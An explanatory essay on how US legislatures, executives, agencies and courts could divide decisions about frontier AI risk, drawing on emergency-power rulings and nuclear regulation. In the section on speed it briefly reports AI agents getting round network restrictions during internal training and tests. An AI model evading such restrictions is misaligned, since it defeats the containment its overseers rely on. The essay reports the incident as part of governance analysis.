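# Which branch of government decides the risks of frontier AI

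## What has to be decided, and who can decide it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them, and the abilities that make a model valuable (writing software, reasoning about biology, carrying out a long task without help) are often the ones that make it dangerous. Somebody has to make a risk tradeoff, deciding how much risk to accept from such a model and for which benefits. In aviation, a public regulator does this. For frontier models, the companies have made most of these decisions themselves, though since 2023 presidents, legislators, judges and regulators have all claimed a share. The European Union divides the work differently. The European Commission drafts many of the measures, and committees of member-state officials vote on them.

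In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the first weeks, in which the company and its partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Defenders can patch the flaws they find, but patching is slow enough to give attackers time to find the same flaws and break in. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to the maintainers of open-source software, 75 had patches by late May. Many of the reports were only weeks old, but some maintainers were already asking the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

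Releasing such a model to everyone would help every small software team that cannot get onto a partner list, but it would also help criminals. Anthropic chose to wait because it judged that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. That may well have been the right decision, but it was a private company's decision about something that affected nearly everyone who uses a computer.

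### The four parts of a risk decision

Deciding whether to release a frontier AI model involves four jobs: setting the acceptable level of risk, finding the facts, acting in the particular case, and reviewing that action. The same people don't have to do all four.

Older industries often set the acceptable level of risk as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and one below one in a million broadly acceptable. The Federal Aviation Administration, not the aircraft makers, sets the tolerable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier AI companies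 mostly write their own thresholds and base them on capability, so that certain safeguards are required once a model can do a certain dangerous thing. These thresholds are a proxy for risk, but they don't specify how likely the harm is or how bad it would be.

Whoever sets the acceptable level of risk also has to pick a baseline. Many companies look at marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a baseline, but they disagree about which baseline to use. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. Releasing a flaw-finding model adds a great deal of risk compared with a world that has no such tools, but almost none if a rival already sells an equally good one. If every company compares itself with its rivals, the total risk can rise a long way without anyone having accepted it.

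No test can determine the acceptable level of risk, because that is a judgment about what people should have to put up with. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues more broadly that any notion of risk contains a view of what is desirable, and that most advocates of risk-based AI rules do not acknowledge this.

Outsiders can check factual questions, such as how many of the flaws are real, how quickly maintainers patch them and how easily a user can get round the safeguards. In the Mythos case, six independent security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but that only 1,094 were that serious. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own two simulated attacks, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both.

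Acting in the particular case means releasing this model, holding it back, or letting 50 organisations use it. Reviewing the action means checking afterwards whether the decider had the authority and a reason, and undoing the decision if not. Anthropic set the level, shared the fact-finding and took the action. It named no outside body that could have overruled its decision.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap across the industry. The researchers write that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop "sit in different hands", and that no structure connects them. Outside evaluators can examine models and warn of risks, but they cannot stop anything. These powers can stay separate as long as each body's work binds the next. For example, a legislature could set the acceptable level of risk in law, a testing institute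 could establish the facts, a government department could order a model off the market, and a judge could hear the company's challenge.

### What each body can do

A legislature makes statutes, written laws that stay in force until a later statute changes them or a court strikes them down. The US Congress could write an acceptable level of risk into a statute, pay for a testing body or create penalties. It can also delegate power to an executive body by statute, usually with limits on its use. Congress has no obligation to act. A bill needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature (or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto), and in the Senate most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Members get their information from hearings, staff and lobbyists, and learn more about what voters and companies want than about what a model can do.

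The executive, meaning the president and the departments, can start at any time. A president can issue an executive order, a written instruction to the executive branch, but the next president can revoke it. Departments can use the powers that Congress has delegated to them, some of which exist only for emergencies. The executive often has the best information in government because it has intelligence agencies, export officials and direct contact with the companies. Its weakness is limited legal authority, since the president needs a statute or a clause of the Constitution to bind a private developer. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect clear authorization from Congress before they accept an executive claim to decide a matter of vast importance.

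An independent agency is a regulator whose heads the president could traditionally remove only for cause, such as neglect of duty, and not over policy disagreements. The Supreme Court revisited that protection in 2026. Congress creates the agency and defines its subject by statute. Within that subject, the agency writes detailed rules, grants or refuses licences and penalises violations. It acts when a company applies, when something goes wrong, or on its own initiative, and it keeps a permanent staff of specialists who have seen many similar cases. It cannot act outside its subject, even if its specialists see a serious risk there.

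A court cannot take up an issue until someone with a concrete injury sues, and it relies mostly on the information the parties present. Its main power over the other bodies is judicial review, in which judges ask whether officials had legal authority, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons, and set the action aside if they did not. In principle, judges do not ask whether they would have made the same decision.

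A full case can take years and frontier AI changes by the month, so the rules for temporary court orders matter a lot. A preliminary injunction is a court order that makes one side stop, or restore the earlier state of affairs, while the case continues. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 Supreme Court decision, whoever asks for one must show that they will probably win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without it, that the balance of hardship favours them and that the order serves the public interest. The judge therefore has to predict both the result and the harm, and a higher court can suspend the order within days.

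Mootness favours whoever acted, because federal courts decide only live disputes. If the government withdraws an order before the judge rules, the case usually ends without a decision on whether the order was lawful. Judges make exceptions, for instance when officials stop only to escape a ruling and could easily start again, or when an action is likely to recur and always ends too soon for a court to review it. Even so, a short-lived order has a decent chance of never facing a final judgment.

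### Speed, stability and legitimacy

Three measures make it possible to compare how these bodies perform.

Speed is measured as the time from the event that prompts a decision to a binding decision, and from a mistake to its correction. The starting date has to be chosen with care. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, got round network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and tests between May and July 2026. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. Counting from May is fairer than counting from the audit, which would leave out two months, because slow fact-finding delays a decision just as slow voting does. For a similar reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish the time to build and the time to check side by side.

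Stability is how long a decision lasts and what it takes to reverse it. We can measure it by counting reversals and noting whether each one required a signature, a new rule after public comment, or votes in both chambers. At the 2024 Supreme Court oral arguments in *Relentless v. Department of Commerce*, a case about how far judges should defer to agencies, Justice Neil Gorsuch described the changes in US broadband rules. The Bush administration read the law one way, the next administration proposed the opposite, the one after that moved back towards the first reading, and the administration then in office was considering another reversal, all without a new statute.

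A bad threshold can also be stable. In political science, a veto player is anyone whose agreement is needed to change a policy, and a common view is that more veto players make policy more durable but harder to adapt. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* (2010) disputes this, using the theory of repeated games to argue that some countries can be both more credible and more adaptable than others. So a system that is slow to change policy is not necessarily a steady one.

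Legitimacy is separate from popularity. We can judge it by asking which statute or constitutional clause gave the decider authority, whether the decider stated reasons, whether the people affected got a hearing, and whether they could take the decision to someone with the power to reverse it. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, gives a similar list when he explains how unelected American regulators answer to the public. They issue rules that limit their own discretion, give reasons and hold hearings, and they work under legislative oversight and judicial review. An order can meet one of these tests and do badly on the rest. For example, a secret directive under a valid statute has legal authority but does little to satisfy the others.

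### The argument for each body

The classic case for a strong executive comes from Alexander Hamilton in *The Federalist 70* (1788), one of the essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. "Decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch", he wrote, come more readily to one person than to any larger number. His other argument, probably the better one, is that a single decider is easier to blame. A governor with a council will claim that the council overruled him, the council will blame the governor, and the public cannot tell whom to punish.

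Both arguments, about speed and about blame, are strong when a dangerous model is about to go on sale, but weaker when the task is to set the standard. Hamilton thought that in a legislature quick decision is "oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement there encourages deliberation and checks the majority's excesses. Setting a general rule about acceptable risk is legislative work, whoever writes the rule. Secrecy also weakens the argument about blame, because voters can hardly judge a president's order if the government withholds the evidence for it.

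In favour of legislatures, Majone quotes the philosopher John Locke's argument that the people delegated the power to make laws to the legislature, which therefore cannot hand it to anyone else. *The Politician and the Judge*, an economics article, offers a more practical defence of elected representatives. They specialise in public decisions, and they have more reason to learn what they need to know than a lone citizen, whose vote hardly matters. But getting them to decide is hard. Majone explains that agreement becomes harder as a bill becomes more specific, because everyone can then see who would bear the burden. Delegating in vague terms spares legislators that fight, and some scholars suspect that it also lets them avoid blame for the result. *The Decline of American Government*, in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes a common worry that divided government and the Senate's filibuster,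 the practice behind the 60-vote hurdle, make legislation too difficult.

James Madison's essays in *The Federalist* (1788) are good support for dividing a risk decision among several bodies. In *The Federalist 47*, he called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny". He was arguing against strict separation, although people quote the line in favour of it. He found the branches mixed in the British constitution and in every American state's. He thought the danger came when those who held the whole of one power also held the whole of another, and he accepted that branches could have a partial share in each other's acts. In *The Federalist 48*, he treated some blending as necessary for the branches to control one another. In *The Federalist 51*, he argued that the division would hold because officials defend the powers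 of their own office ("Ambition must be made to counteract ambition") and because the state and federal governments also check each other.

NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* explains why the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes doubt that ambition works this way. They argue that politicians are more loyal to their party than to their institution, so when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, as has happened more often than not since 1832, Congress mostly stops checking the president. Judges then tend to uphold his actions because Congress has approved them or at least stayed silent. Strong judicial review may be possible "only when least necessary". Elinson (2023) replies in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* that scholars underestimate conflict within parties. That seems fair, but a check that relies on a rebellious faction in the president's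 own party is much weaker than the one Madison described.

Majone argues that independent agencies make policy promises believable because they are one step removed from elections. Elected politicians work to the next election, and no legislature can bind its successor, so others have reason to doubt that a policy will last. His main example is the electricity or water company, which cannot move its plant once it is built. Politicians are then tempted to win votes by forcing prices below cost, and a company that expects this will not build. Nearly thirty American states set up utility commissions between 1907 and 1922. According to one historical account, they did so to stop cities from imposing rules that would scare off investment.

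The same logic applies to frontier models. Developers will spend more on safety testing if they expect the requirement to outlast the current administration, and the public has more reason to trust a limit that nobody can loosen for a popular product launch. But commitment makes it harder to adapt when circumstances change. Bo argues in *Supermajority voting rules* that a committee with a well-chosen supermajority requirement can commit itself and still respond to surprises.

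A harder objection concerns the right to decide. The political scientist Marver Bernstein complained in 1955 that independent commissions substitute "the voice of the expert for the voice of the people". Majone would make commissions more accountable while keeping them independent, though he grants that politicians can delegate their powers but not their legitimacy. The objection is stronger for some decisions than others. Experts have a strong claim to find the facts and apply a standard consistently, but no better claim than anyone else to decide how many deaths or break-ins are tolerable.

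The case for courts is that people in power should be bound by law, and that someone else must say what the law is. Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 78* that judges can hold the other branches to the Constitution with little danger to anyone's liberty, because they control neither the army nor the budget and keep their posts during good behaviour. In the *Relentless* hearing, Gorsuch added that courts provide stability. Once the Supreme Court has interpreted a statute, the question is settled, whereas an agency that receives judicial deference can keep changing its interpretation.

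Justice Elena Kagan gave the best reply in the same hearing. "Judges should know what they don't know," she said, and asked whether the lawyers wanted courts to decide if a new product was a drug or a dietary supplement. Roman Martinez, who argued against deference, answered that judges would still listen to the agency's experts but would not have to obey them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked how a statute could have one best reading when the justices often split five to four. In June 2024, in the companion case *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court ended the rule of deference. Judges now have the last word on what a vague AI statute means, which gives Congress a reason to spell out the choices it wants an agency to make.

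## Emergency powers in US courts, from the 1952 steel seizure to the 2026 tariff ruling

Emergency statutes are often deliberately vague because legislators cannot list in advance everything a crisis might require. A president who wanted to stop a dangerous AI model within days would probably rely on one of these statutes, and the developer would probably sue. The Supreme Court has never ruled on an emergency order to stop an AI model, but since 1952 it has ruled on emergency orders about steel, rent, vaccines and tariffs. The arguments in those cases focused much more on whether Congress had granted the power than on how bad the crisis was.

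### The steel mills

In the spring of 1952, during the Korean War, the United Steelworkers of America were about to strike. On 8 April President Harry Truman issued Executive Order 10340, which directed Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize the steel mills, according to Longhouse's summary of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Truman could instead have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 to order the strikers back to work for eighty days, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains. But Congress had passed that law over his veto, and many people saw it as hostile to labour.

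The steel companies sued. The justices heard *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) on 12 and 13 May and ruled 6–3 against Truman on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry on the case, all five justices who joined him also wrote their own opinions, and only Black and William O. Douglas insisted on specific constitutional or statutory authority for such a seizure. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the military and economic emergencies justified the seizure.

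Of the opinions in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, judges today rely most on the concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who had been legal adviser to a president. Jackson began by acknowledging that broad, undefined presidential powers have practical advantages and grave dangers. He then sorted presidential acts into three categories, according to what Congress had done about the subject.

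A president's power is strongest when Congress has expressly or implicitly authorized the act. In 2001, for example, the president used an emergency statute to block diamond imports from an insurgent regime in Sierra Leone, the kind of action Congress wrote that statute to allow.

When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president's authority to use it is uncertain and depends heavily on circumstances. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which arose from the settlement of the Iran hostage crisis, the Supreme Court found that the emergency statute did not authorize the president to suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran. It upheld the suspension anyway, partly because Congress had shown that it accepted broad executive action in that field.

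A president's power is weakest when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, and Jackson put the steel seizure in that category. Justice Harold Burton's concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* helps to explain why. Burton pointed out that Congress had already provided at least two procedures for such an emergency, and Truman had used neither.

Jackson also answered the argument for speed that Hamilton had made in *The Federalist*. Lawmaking by parliamentary deliberation has "defects, delays and inconveniences", he wrote in a passage reprinted in Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, but nobody has found another way to preserve free government for long. When an order comes from one person's will, he added, those it affects "cannot learn the limit of their rights". This objection is practical as well as constitutional, because a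 company that can plan around a statute will find it very hard to plan around a power whose limits even the president may not know.

### Two pandemic orders

Presidents rarely admit to acting without Congress. Their lawyers usually cite an old, broadly worded statute and argue that Congress authorized the action, which would put it in Jackson's strongest category. Judges then have to decide how much power the statute grants. Under the major questions doctrine, they require clear authorization from Congress, and wording that could possibly cover the action is not enough. They apply the doctrine most readily when the president claims a power that nobody had found in the statute before.

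The eviction case is an early example from the pandemic. In March 2020 Congress banned evictions for 120 days from homes with federal support. The ban expired in July, and Congress did not renew it. In September the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, banned evictions from all residential property nationwide, with penalties of up to $250,000 in fines and a year in jail. Congress extended this ban by one month, and the CDC then extended it several more times.

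The CDC relied on a 1944 law that authorizes regulations "necessary to prevent the introduction, transmission, or spread of communicable diseases". The law's next sentence lists measures such as inspection, fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals, followed by "other measures". The agency reasoned that evicted tenants would move, some of them to other states, and that some would carry the virus.

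A federal judge ruled in May 2021 that the CDC's eviction ban was unlawful but let it continue during the appeal. The landlords asked the Supreme Court to end the ban immediately, and the Court refused by a 5–4 vote. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority, agreed that the CDC had exceeded its authority. He voted to leave the ban in place because it had only a few weeks left and the extra time would help officials hand out rental aid.

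The eviction moratorium lapsed on 31 July 2021, and three days later the CDC reimposed it in areas with high transmission. On 26 August, the Supreme Court blocked it in *Alabama Assn. of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Servs.* (2021). The majority called the 1944 law the CDC relied on "a wafer-thin reed" for such a sweeping power. Between 6 and 17 million tenants were at risk of eviction, and the majority asked whether the CDC could also order free grocery deliveries to the sick. Citing *Youngstown*, it said agencies may not act unlawfully "even in pursuit of desirable ends".

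Justice Stephen Breyer made a strong argument from the law's text in his dissent, which Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan joined. The law lets the CDC impose quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a limit on evictions does. Health departments had used eviction bans against influenza in 1920, before Congress wrote the law. In 2020, Congress extended the CDC's ban and cited the section in dispute. Breyer also objected to deciding the case as an emergency matter, without full briefing or argument, when COVID-19 cases had reached 150,000 a day.

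The workplace vaccine rule went through the courts faster. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) published it on 5 November 2021. Employers with at least 100 workers had to ensure that each worker was either vaccinated or tested weekly and masked. NAAG's *Supreme Court Report* traces the litigation. An appeals court in one region promptly suspended the rule, and a lottery then sent all the challenges to another appeals court, where a panel revived it by two votes to one. The Supreme Court heard argument on 7 January 2022 and blocked the rule on 13 January, again by 6–3 and 69 days after publication. The majority did not read the statute's aim of "safe and healthful working conditions" as permission for a general public health measure covering 84 million people. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Stays OSHA Vaccine-Or-Testing Mandate* reports that the majority found it telling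 that OSHA had never adopted such a rule in half a century.

On the same day, the Court allowed a vaccine mandate for health-care workers, as Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Nixes OSHA Vaccine-Or-Test Mandate But Okays Healthcare Worker Vaccine Mandate* describes. It covered facilities that take part in Medicare and Medicaid, the federal health insurance programmes. Telling the hospitals it pays how to protect patients is much closer to a health department's ordinary work than the vaccine-or-test mandate was to OSHA's. If the same reasoning applied to AI, an agency could more easily set conditions for models that the government buys than for models in general.

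Both pandemic rulings were temporary orders based on the majority's prediction of how the case would be decided, yet they were enough to end the policies.

### How Congress ends an emergency

Courts are one check on emergency power, and Congress is supposed to be another. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares a national emergency gains access to powers in many other statutes. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee found that four emergencies were still in force, including one that Truman had declared in 1950 over "communist imperialism". POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* lists the safeguards that Congress adopted in response. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress would regularly consider whether to end it, and could do so at any time by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass without needing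 the president's signature.

In the 1983 immigration case *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions by its own vote. The justices held that Congress can change what the executive may lawfully do only by passing the same text in both chambers and presenting it to the president. In 1985 Congress therefore amended the 1976 act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, to end an emergency.

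The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) quotes Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change but thought it made little practical difference. He argued that if a majority in Congress disagreed with the president, the two sides would be at an impasse under either procedure. The emergency at the southern border shows why he was wrong.

President Donald Trump declared that emergency on 15 February 2019 to obtain money for a border wall. The House voted to end it on 26 February, by 245 to 182, and the Senate, which Republicans controlled, agreed on 14 March by 59 to 41. Under the 1976 version of the act, the emergency would have ended that day. Instead Trump vetoed the resolution on 15 March, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 short of the two-thirds it needed. Six months later both chambers passed a second resolution, Trump vetoed it too,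 and the Senate's override vote, 53 to 36, also fell short. These votes support Elinson's point about conflict within parties, because some Republicans did vote against Trump, but far too few to reach the threshold that *Chadha* had created.

Congress has also neglected its remaining tools. Under the act, each chamber must meet every six months to consider a vote on each emergency, but the Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress or its committees doing so between 1980 and 2005. The House has passed special rules that turn off the act's fast-track procedure for particular emergencies. By February 2025, members had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency, and one had become law, ending the COVID-19 emergency three years after its declaration.

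Some legislators want emergencies to end unless Congress votes to continue them. Under H.R. 3908, a House bill, a declaration would lapse after 20 session days without a joint resolution of approval. The *Article One Act* (2026), another House proposal, would also restrict a president from declaring a new emergency after Congress had failed to approve the first. Either reform would suit a fast-moving technology quite well, because the president could still act on the first day, but a longer halt would need a vote in Congress.

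### The tariff ruling

In 2025 Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 to impose tariffs on most US imports. The act applies when the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then "investigate", "regulate", "nullify", "prevent or prohibit" a long list of transactions, including imports and exports, in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The list of powers has nine verbs and does not include the words "tariff", "duty" or "tax".

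On 1 February 2025 Trump announced tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, citing illegal drugs. On 2 April he announced tariffs of at least 10% on nearly all trading partners, citing the trade deficit. Within about a week the April rate on Chinese goods rose from 34% to 84% and then, a day later, to 125%. Emergency powers let a president correct a mistake very quickly, but they also allow abrupt changes like these, and importers had to price their goods while the rates kept changing.

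Small businesses and twelve states sued and won in the lower courts, but those courts suspended their rulings during the appeals, so customs officers kept collecting the tariffs. The Supreme Court heard the cases on 5 November 2025. On 20 February 2026, it held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. By then the government had collected about $170 billion, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), and the justices did not decide how it would repay the money.

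| Emergency action | Start | Supreme Court stops it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | 8 April 1952 | 2 June 1952 | 55 days |
| Eviction ban, first version | September 2020 | 26 August 2021 (as reissued) | nearly 12 months |
| Eviction ban, reissued version | 3 August 2021 | 26 August 2021 | 23 days |
| Workplace vaccine rule | 5 November 2021 | 13 January 2022 | 69 days |
| First IEEPA tariffs | 1 February 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 384 days |

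The difficulty of the legal question explains little of why the reissued eviction ban lasted 23 days and the tariffs 384. The ban fell quickly because the same parties had already argued the case in every court. People under an order are affected most by whether it stays in force while judges decide the case, as the tariffs did.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion, and six justices agreed that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. "Regulate" does not usually mean "tax", and the government could not name any other statute in which the power to regulate includes the power to tax. IEEPA covers exports as well as imports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional. When Congress does delegate tariff power, it uses words like "duty" and sets limits on rates, duration or procedure.

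The majority split on the major questions doctrine. Roberts argued that the tariffs also failed under it, since no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century and the sums were far larger than in any earlier case. Government lawyers had said the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, because Congress writes them broadly so that presidents can respond to the unforeseen. Roberts rejected this, quoting Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" and noting that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still running, including the one over the Iranian hostages. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion, so it is not binding precedent, though Arnold & Porter calls it a holding that lawyers can use in other cases.

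Although the passage drew only three votes, it fits with earlier rulings. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), a majority of the Court refused to read a different emergency statute as allowing the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans, and the pandemic rulings also involved emergencies. A public health agency is therefore unlikely to escape the doctrine by pointing to a crisis. The law is less settled in foreign affairs, where the president has some constitutional powers of his own. Roberts refused to make a foreign affairs exception for tariffs, but mainly because peacetime tariffs belong to Congress alone, and he did not say how the doctrine should apply to other powers.

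Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. She counted 99 combinations of IEEPA's nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction. On the government's reading, only one of them would have raised revenue. Gorsuch accused her of inconsistency, because she had read broad wording broadly in the pandemic and student loan cases. She replied that she had applied the same method to different statutes.

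Kavanaugh dissented with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He noted that President Richard Nixon had imposed a 10% tariff in 1971, and that an appeals court upheld it under an older law with the same words, "regulate" and "importation". Congress copied those words into IEEPA two years after that ruling. He also thought it strange that a president could not charge one dollar on imports from China when everyone agreed that IEEPA lets him block them all. The majority answered that a tax differs in kind from a ban, and that one narrow decision by a lower court could not settle what Congress meant.

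Kavanaugh correctly predicted that the ruling might not limit presidents much, since other statutes allow tariffs with a few more procedural steps. Trump soon announced new tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, though that section caps them at 15% and 150 days, limits the old tariffs did not have. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) notes that the government's own lawyers had earlier told a court that Section 122 had no obvious application to trade deficits.

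### An emergency order to halt an AI model

If a president declared an emergency and ordered an American company to stop running a frontier model, the reasoning that united six justices against the tariffs would not apply, because a halt raises no revenue. IEEPA lets the president "prohibit" some transactions, and Kagan wrote that quotas and quarantines fit naturally among its powers. The majority also declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports.

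IEEPA's other conditions are harder to meet. The threat must come in substantial part from outside the United States, and the property must be something in which a foreign country or national has an interest. An order that stops a company from serving customers in a hostile state, or from sending it a copy of the model, fits reasonably well. An order to stop serving a hospital in Ohio, because the model might help an American criminal, doesn't seem to fit at all. The government would have to argue that foreign hackers were the real danger, or that foreign customers or shareholders had an interest in the model. The statute's phrase "any interest" is broad, so the argument is not hopeless. But IEEPA also exempts informational materials, and the developer would argue that a model's answers qualify.

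Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to grant new and enormous powers clearly. Roberts, Gorsuch and probably Barrett seem likely to apply it if a president shuts down a product that millions of people use under a statute that presidents have mostly used for sanctions, though Barrett accepts less obvious signs of permission than Gorsuch does. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would drop the doctrine for foreign affairs, but all three voted against the eviction ban and the vaccine rule, which were domestic. Kagan and Sotomayor took the opposite side in both pandemic cases and might read a broad safety power generously. A predicted vote count would be worth little, because the result would depend so much on how foreign the threat looked.

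This gives the government a reason to present a halt as a foreign issue even when the danger is mostly domestic. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models rested on export controls, a separate power over what leaves the country. The Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, is another possible basis for a halt. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers report on their models.

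Without a statute, a president who ordered a halt to an AI model would have to rely on the president's own powers, as Truman did. Congress has not set up a procedure for halting a model, so a court might place the order in Jackson's uncertain middle category, which would put the president in a stronger position than Truman's. But stopping a lawful business would require a broader claim of presidential power than Truman made, since his order kept the mills producing.

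Delay would help whichever side won the first temporary order. If a halt stayed in force for as long as the tariffs did, the model would probably be obsolete by the time the developer won. Importers can hope for refunds, but a developer would not be repaid for a lost year of sales. In the eviction case the justices counted unrecoverable rent as irreparable harm, and a developer could make the same argument for a quick injunction. The government would answer that a release can't be undone either, since winning on appeal would not recover stolen files or a released pathogen. A judge would have to weigh those two harms within days, probably with much of the evidence classified.

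## Nuclear power: how Congress, an agency and the courts divided one risk decision

Congress has no procedure for halting an AI model, but in the 1940s it legislated quickly for another dangerous technology. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, 360 days after the United States bombed Hiroshima. Much of the argument over the law was about who would run the atomic programme. The War Department backed a bill that would have given serving officers a role. Scientists from the bomb project lobbied against the bill, and Senator Brien McMahon sponsored the alternative that became law. It gave the programme to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The president chose its five members and the Senate confirmed them.

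Congress also kept an unusual amount of control for itself. The act created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. Every bill on the subject went to this committee, which could send legislation to both chambers, as joint committees almost never can. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Members stayed for years and learned the subject, and the rest of Congress mostly followed them because they saw secrets that their colleagues could not. This partly answers the complaint that legislators know too little about technology. But a small committee that works in secret with one agency can easily become its advocate, and Congress abolished this one in 1977. Congress as a whole could also block some nuclear agreements with other countries by its own resolution, until the Supreme Court ended such vetoes in *Chadha*.

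The 360 days slightly overstate how quickly Congress can act. The government already owned the bomb project, and the act kept reactors and their fuel in public hands, so no company stood to lose a product. Frontier models belong to companies with customers, shareholders and lawyers, which could oppose a law that threatened their products.

### Private reactors and a divided regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run reactors under licence. The Supreme Court later described the process in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978). A utility needed one permit to build a plant and a separate licence to operate it. Staff of the Atomic Energy Commission and a panel of outside scientists, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed each application. A three-member board then held a public hearing before granting a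 construction permit, and the losing side could appeal within the agency and then to a court. Before a reactor could run, the Commission had to find that it would provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", but Congress did not say how much protection was adequate.

The first contested case was about a reactor on Lake Erie, roughly 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. In 1956 the safeguards committee advised that it did not have enough information to call the reactor safe at that site. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway and did not publish the advice. Members of the Joint Committee were furious, and in 1957 Congress wrote the safeguards committee into law and made its reports public.

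Several unions objected that the reactor would endanger their members. *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, reports that the AEC confirmed the permit in 1959 and an appeals court then set it aside. The Supreme Court restored the permit in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The AEC had found reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run at the site without undue risk, and had put off the definite safety finding until the company asked to operate the reactor. The justices held that Congress had intended this step-by-step procedure, and that the AEC did not need "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor near a large city.

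Justice Douglas, dissenting with Justice Black, warned that the company would have spent millions by the time the AEC decided whether the reactor was safe to operate, and that the pressure to approve it would be enormous. Licensing frontier models poses the same problem. If a regulator waits until a model is ready for release, the company has already paid to train it, but an earlier review has to judge a model that does not exist yet. The Lake Erie reactor started up in 1963. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and part of the core melted, though nobody was hurt.

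By the early 1970s many critics doubted that one agency could both promote reactors and judge their safety. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the AEC, giving its licensing and regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its research and weapons work to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The president could remove an NRC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

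### How far judges may second-guess the regulator

Two Supreme Court rulings about nuclear waste largely settled the courts' role. The AEC did not want to argue about waste in every licensing case, so it wrote a general rule with a table of numbers that boards would use for each plant. At a two-day hearing in February 1973, interested groups could make statements but not cross-examine the agency's experts. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged both the rule and the licence of the Vermont Yankee plant. The federal appeals court in Washington threw out the waste part of the rule because it thought the procedures were inadequate.

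In *Vermont Yankee* all seven justices who took part voted to reverse. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency to announce a proposed rule, take comments and explain the result. The Court held that the agency normally decides whether to add any other procedures. Justice William Rehnquist gave a good practical reason for this. If judges could demand whatever procedure looked best in hindsight, agencies would protect themselves by holding something like a trial for every rule.

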